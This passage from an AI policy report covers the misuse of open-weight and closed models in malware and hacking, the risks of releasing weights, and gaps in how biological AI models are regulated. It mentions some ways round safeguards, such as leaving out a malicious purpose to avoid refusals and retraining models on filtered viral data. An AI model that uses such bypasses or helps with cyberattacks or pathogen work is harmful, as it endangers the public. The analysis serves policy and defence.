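In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware that attackers had emailed to government bodies. The malware used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder model to write commands that collected information about the infected computer and copied documents. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military intelligence group APT28. The added danger was small, since any competent programmer could have written the commands in advance. The malware also reached the model through Hugging Face's servers, so the company could block its access.

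The following month, the security company ESET found ransomware that used gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI had published three weeks earlier, to write its own scripts as it ran. The ransomware turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. There was no sign that anyone had used it in an attack, but it showed that malware can use a model on a private machine, where no hosting company can intervene.

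Chatbots that help criminals can run on closed models as well as open-weight ones. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks described two bots that sellers had advertised on a hacking forum under the name WormGPT. One used Mistral's open-weight Mixtral and the other used xAI's closed Grok. Of the two developers, only xAI could cut off the bot that used its model.

Fake nude pictures have done more documented harm to ordinary people. The California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1000 described such pictures of schoolchildren. Rules for frontier models would not have prevented that harm, because training an image generator takes far less compute than the thresholds in those rules.

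None of these cases involved mass harm, but that is weak evidence that serious misuse is rare. Investigators usually learn of misuse when they catch the malware or when a hosting company notices it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic discovered this by monitoring its own service, then banned the accounts and notified the victims. If the group had used a private copy of an open model, no developer would have seen the requests.

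### Added risk and irreversible release

Moonshot defended releasing K3.1 Pro on the grounds that the model adds little risk. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company's aim not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot said K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

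This is essentially NTIA's argument from marginal risk, and the principle is sound. If attackers can already do something easily, restricting one more model that could help them achieves little and deprives defenders of a tool. AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety research. Open models can also save defenders money. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched.

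But Moonshot should have compared against what attackers could otherwise use, which was earlier open models and whatever help they could get from a closed model despite its safeguards. To measure Mythos 5's full ability, AISI had to disable its safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. In June the US government had required a licence before Anthropic could let any foreigner use Mythos 5, as Khawam recounts. By November, anyone could download a model that did about as well on AISI's networks.

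Open-weight models vary in how often they refuse malicious requests. Just Security reports that a DeepSeek model refused none of CAISI's requests for help with cyberattacks and online fraud, while similar American models refused almost every one. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's test, but it never refused to develop an exploit when CAISI didn't state a malicious purpose, so a criminal can avoid a refusal by leaving the purpose out.

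The size of the best open models limits the added risk for now. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and running them requires expensive hardware. On the day Moonshot published the weights, seven companies were selling access to K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter, so most people would find it easier to rent access than to run their own copy. Those companies can monitor customers and close accounts. A state or a wealthy criminal group can avoid that oversight by running its own copy, and smaller models will probably reach the same ability later.

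The argument from irreversible release is about how long the added risk lasts. Suppose a published model causes 10 units of extra harm in its first month, and better defences reduce the monthly harm by a tenth each month. The total is

10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100 units

If the same model were hosted and its developer withdrew it after two months, the total harm would be 10 + 9 = 19. If defences instead halved the harm every month, the total would be 20 for the open-weight model and 15 for the hosted one, so the ability to withdraw the model would matter much less.

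Irreversibility therefore matters most where defences improve slowly. Google can patch Chrome within days, but a hospital may run the same outdated equipment for years. Biological defences are slower still, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update. But irreversibility alone is no reason to withhold a model, since a harmless model does no damage however long people keep it. For K3.1 Pro, the added risk looks large enough to justify a delay while defenders prepare. The case for a permanent ban is weaker, because organisations can fix many of the weaknesses the model can exploit.

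### Whether more duties would have helped

The duties that the EU waives for smaller open models would have done very little to prevent misuse. Documentation of a developer's tests could help a company decide whether to build on a model, or help a regulator choose which models to examine, but it would not stop an attacker from using a model that has already been published.

California's and New York's safety frameworks would have revealed more about Moonshot's decision to release its model but would not have prevented it, because neither state bans releasing a model that its developer has found dangerous. Moonshot disclosed some of its results voluntarily.

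The EU's systemic-risk duties are stronger because they require developers to reduce risks. Moonshot tested its model and removed security data from the training, yet the model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. The Commission could argue that these steps were not enough, for instance because Moonshot should have given defenders more time before publishing the weights. But the Commission would have to make that argument before publication for it to have much effect.

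A government test before release would have been more useful. The assessment of K3 shows that such a test is practical, since AISI and CAISI published their results a week after the hosted launch and four days before the deadline for the weights. With K3.1 Pro, AISI's results came about five weeks after the weights. A 30-day review starting at the hosted launch would have delayed the release of the weights by about 18 days and could have warned companies while Moonshot still had the only copies. In that time a well-run company could have fixed its most exposed systems, though many others would have done nothing.

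Only a power to stop publication could have kept the weights from attackers altogether. SB 1047 and the earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned unreasonably risky releases, but by the compute estimate above, K3.1 Pro was too small for either bill to cover.

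## Research models in biology that fall outside the rules

Biological AI models are much smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and general AI laws cover almost none of them. These models learn from proteins and genetic sequences much as a language model learns from text. A protein is a chain of amino acids that biologists write as a string of letters. By learning to fill in missing letters, a model learns patterns that let it predict a protein's shape, estimate what a mutation will do, or design proteins and stretches of DNA not found in nature. Researchers use these models to develop drugs and vaccines, but the same abilities might help someone make a virus or toxin more dangerous.

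ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, is a prominent example. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) explains that a user enters whatever is known about a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free for academic research. The company offers the 7-billion- and 98-billion-parameter versions only through an API with safety filters.

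### Small, academic and widely shared

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Universities built most of them, although companies are more prominent among the best-known ones. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and known training compute ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks progress depends more on good data than on compute. About one in five is a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, most often one of Meta's ESM-2 protein models.

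About 58% of the developers publish the code for running their model and 46% share the training data, but only 23% publish the weights. Fewer than 4% of the models are available only through an API. The field is more open than the figure for weights suggests, because anyone with the data and the training code can retrain a small model cheaply. Academic habits explain much of this openness. Even *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a proposal to restrict some data, accepts that open access speeds up discovery and lets others reproduce results.

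Precautions are rare. Leaving out large language models such as GPT-5.2, Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 1.4% of the models.

### Why general AI laws miss them

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The guidelines' reason is that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". A protein model produces none of these outputs. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the AI Act does not meaningfully regulate the protein model ESM3, even though the Act's preamble names biological weapons among the risks the Act is meant to address.

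They also write that the smallest ESM3 passes the compute half of the test, at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. That figure can hardly be right for a model of its size. With the 771 billion tokens they report, the usual estimate is

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The higher figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better. The downloadable ESM3 therefore probably fails both parts of the test, so dropping the language requirement alone would not cover it.

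The European Commission says that a model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it shows significant generality and performs a wide range of tasks well. The Act's criteria for designating systemic-risk models also mention biological sequences as a type of input or output. Qureshi and colleagues therefore suggest that the Commission designate ESM3 under its existing powers, which they consider the easiest short-term remedy. They also propose broadening the guidelines, amending the Act so that a model can be classified as posing systemic risk without being general-purpose, and using other EU laws, such as export controls.

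Amending the Act would be slow, but it fits the problem best, because people worry about what ESM3 can do in biology, not about its generality. Classing it as general-purpose would achieve little on its own, because only the systemic-risk duties would require the developer to assess and reduce the danger of misuse.

The Act's exemption for scientific research would cover many university models anyway. The laws of California, New York and Illinois apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, about a hundred times the compute used in the largest known training runs in biology. China's Interim Measures exempt research institutions that do not offer AI services to the public. The US government chooses models for its voluntary review based on how capable they are at cyberattacks, so a protein model would not qualify even if it were closed.

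### The 2023 order's lower threshold

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on their safety tests and security for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 FLOP. The order did not exempt open-weight models. The EU's later threshold is also 10^23 FLOP but covers almost entirely different models.

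At the time, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found one biological model above the threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B, which had used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Its developers were Tsinghua University and a company based in China, so an American reporting rule could not easily cover them. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

The word "primarily" left a gap in the rule. A developer could train a language model with 10^25 FLOP on data that included every known protein sequence and still not have to report it, because most of the data would be text. Galactica-120B, a language model whose training data included protein databases, had already used more than 10^23 FLOP and probably fell outside the rule for this reason.

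President Trump revoked the order, including its biological threshold, on 20 January 2025. A Treasury rule that restricts American investment in certain technologies in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, contains a similar threshold. According to LexBlog, the rule prohibits transactions involving AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data is primarily biological sequences. It governs who may invest in a developer but sets no safety requirements for the model.

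The table shows how these thresholds would treat a protein model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Rules | Threshold | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^23 FLOP, mainly biological data | Reports to the government, until January 2025 |
| EU guidelines | 10^23 FLOP, with language, image or video output | Not presumed to be general-purpose |
| California, New York, Illinois | 10^26 FLOP | None |
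| US Treasury investment rule | 10^24 FLOP, mainly biological data | Ban on certain American investments if the developer is Chinese |

Even a low compute threshold may select the wrong biological models. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question whether compute is a good proxy for their risks. Evidence from 2026 suggests it is a poor one. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that small purpose-built tools still beat large biological models at specific tasks. In *ViroBench*, a set of tests on virus genomes, Dong (2026) found that the diversity of a model's training data mattered more than its number of parameters.

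### The 2025 risk index

In 2025, the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to measure the danger more directly with their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools. They started with 1,131 tools from 76 countries and selected 57 of the most advanced for assessment. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the assessors sorted the tools into eight categories, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They rated each tool on its capabilities relevant to misuse, then on its maturity and availability, and combined the ratings into one score.

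RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 tools "Red", the class of highest concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 61.5% of the highest-risk tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open source.

Availability counts towards the score, so an open tool is more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable closed one. The high share of open tools in the Red class therefore does not show that open tools are more capable of harm. Still, eight tools of high concern can no longer be recalled, and a law exempting all open-source models would exempt most of the Red class.

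The index does not name the tools it assessed, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. This avoids giving a list of tools to anyone who might misuse them, but it also prevents outside scientists from checking the ratings.

The index is a snapshot, and most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the study. RAND is building an observatory that will track new tools continuously, with summaries for the public and detailed assessments for trusted government users. It will also offer developers a voluntary calculator for estimating their model's risk before deciding how to release it.

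NTI's spring 2026 survey describes recent progress as steady refinement, with no fundamental shift. It also reports that biological models still have difficulty predicting the effects of viral mutations and do badly on cases that differ greatly from their training data.

### Leaving viruses out of the training data

The best-known voluntary safeguard is to leave data on viruses out of training. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. EvolutionaryScale left many viral proteins out of the data for the open version of ESM3. Both models then did worse on tasks involving viruses.

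However, anyone with the weights can train the model further on the missing data. Researchers did this with Evo 2 and improved its predictions about viruses that infect humans. Nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so the researchers could not tell how much of the lost ability had returned.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares ESM-2 models trained with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Several of its authors are from the UK's AI Security Institute. Leaving the proteins out weakened the models' predictions about viruses and barely affected their other abilities. The effect grew with model size. Further training on the excluded proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost an individual could afford.

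Excluding data from training is a more durable safeguard than refusal training in language models, but it offers little protection in a small biological model, which costs little to retrain. Maiwald and colleagues found that the cost of recovering the lost capabilities rises with model size and might become an obstacle for much larger models. They did each training run only once, and on a single model family. They also measured how well the models predict, not how much the models would help an attacker.

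Data exclusion is still worth doing for models that stay on the developer's servers, where users cannot freely retrain the weights. For published weights, it mainly stops people who lack the skill or patience to reverse it.

### Whether the evidence justifies new rules

Some scientists doubt that biological models need rules yet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviews the research and finds it early-stage, often speculative and limited in its methods. As Qureshi and colleagues summarise this position, current tools are capable but unlikely to add much to the real danger. A design is harmless until someone makes it in a laboratory, which takes materials and practical skill that the software does not supply.

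Qureshi and colleagues reply that a tool need not make an attack possible by itself, since making several steps easier raises the chance of completing them all. Suppose an attack takes seven independent steps, and a tool raises the chance of success at four of them from 50% to 60%. The overall chance is then multiplied by

(0.6 ÷ 0.5)^4 ≈ 2.1

This reply is sound as far as it goes, but twice a negligible chance is still negligible if almost everyone fails at one of the other steps. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how hard the laboratory work is, which software tests cannot settle. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings of the steps are subjective. The doubts are a good reason not to require a licence for every protein model, but a weaker objection to asking the developers of the few tools in the Red class to assess them before release.

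### Limits on data and access

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes keeping most biological data open and sorting new pathogen data into tiers by risk, with controls only on the narrow part that could give models worrying abilities. Maiwald and colleagues offer some support for this approach, since their models learned little about virus families missing from the training data. However, most of the relevant sequences are already public, so restrictions can slow the development of new abilities but cannot withdraw the old data. Restrictions would also burden scientists who study outbreaks if they had to apply for access.

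Managed access places controls on the model itself. NTI's framework has three elements: grading tools by risk, giving different users different levels of access, and checking that users are legitimate. Google DeepMind already limits AlphaProteo, a protein design model, to selected researchers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, discusses making a version of this compulsory. The government would identify the riskiest tools and require risk assessments and safeguards for them, such as limiting full access to researchers with relevant expertise.

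Managed access is incompatible with publishing the weights, so it would end open release of the riskiest tools. RAND also recommends protecting biological tools and datasets in an August 2026 plan, and Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) points out that these same tools and datasets are behind some of today's most exciting medical advances. Managed access would require someone to vet users, and a university group with no budget for this might stop sharing its model. Scientists at little-known institutions would probably find it hardest to prove their legitimacy. The burden would be tolerable for a dozen or so tools but not for a thousand. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief, likewise focuses on tools that materially help with design and engineering, and leaves out many that only analyse or defend.

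### Screening DNA orders

A third proposal is to screen DNA orders instead of regulating the models. Laboratories commonly order DNA from specialised companies, which can check the requested sequence and the customer before shipping. These checks work the same way whether the customer designed the sequence with an open model, a closed model or no model, and they require nothing from the academics who publish models.

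*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces how screening in the United States moved from voluntary industry practice to action by presidents and Congress, with support from both parties and the industry. The United Kingdom, the EU and New Zealand have parallel initiatives. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers. The main gap is among American buyers without federal funding. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the government's new policy doesn't cover them, and only Congress can extend it.

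Screening has technical limits too. Zakaria describes how Microsoft researchers found that AI-designed sequences could get past existing screening software, which led to better detection methods. Google DeepMind has since developed SynthID Bio, a proof of concept for watermarking AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as a way to give DNA companies more confidence in what they ship. However, as with pictures, the absence of a watermark doesn't prove that a protein wasn't designed by AI.
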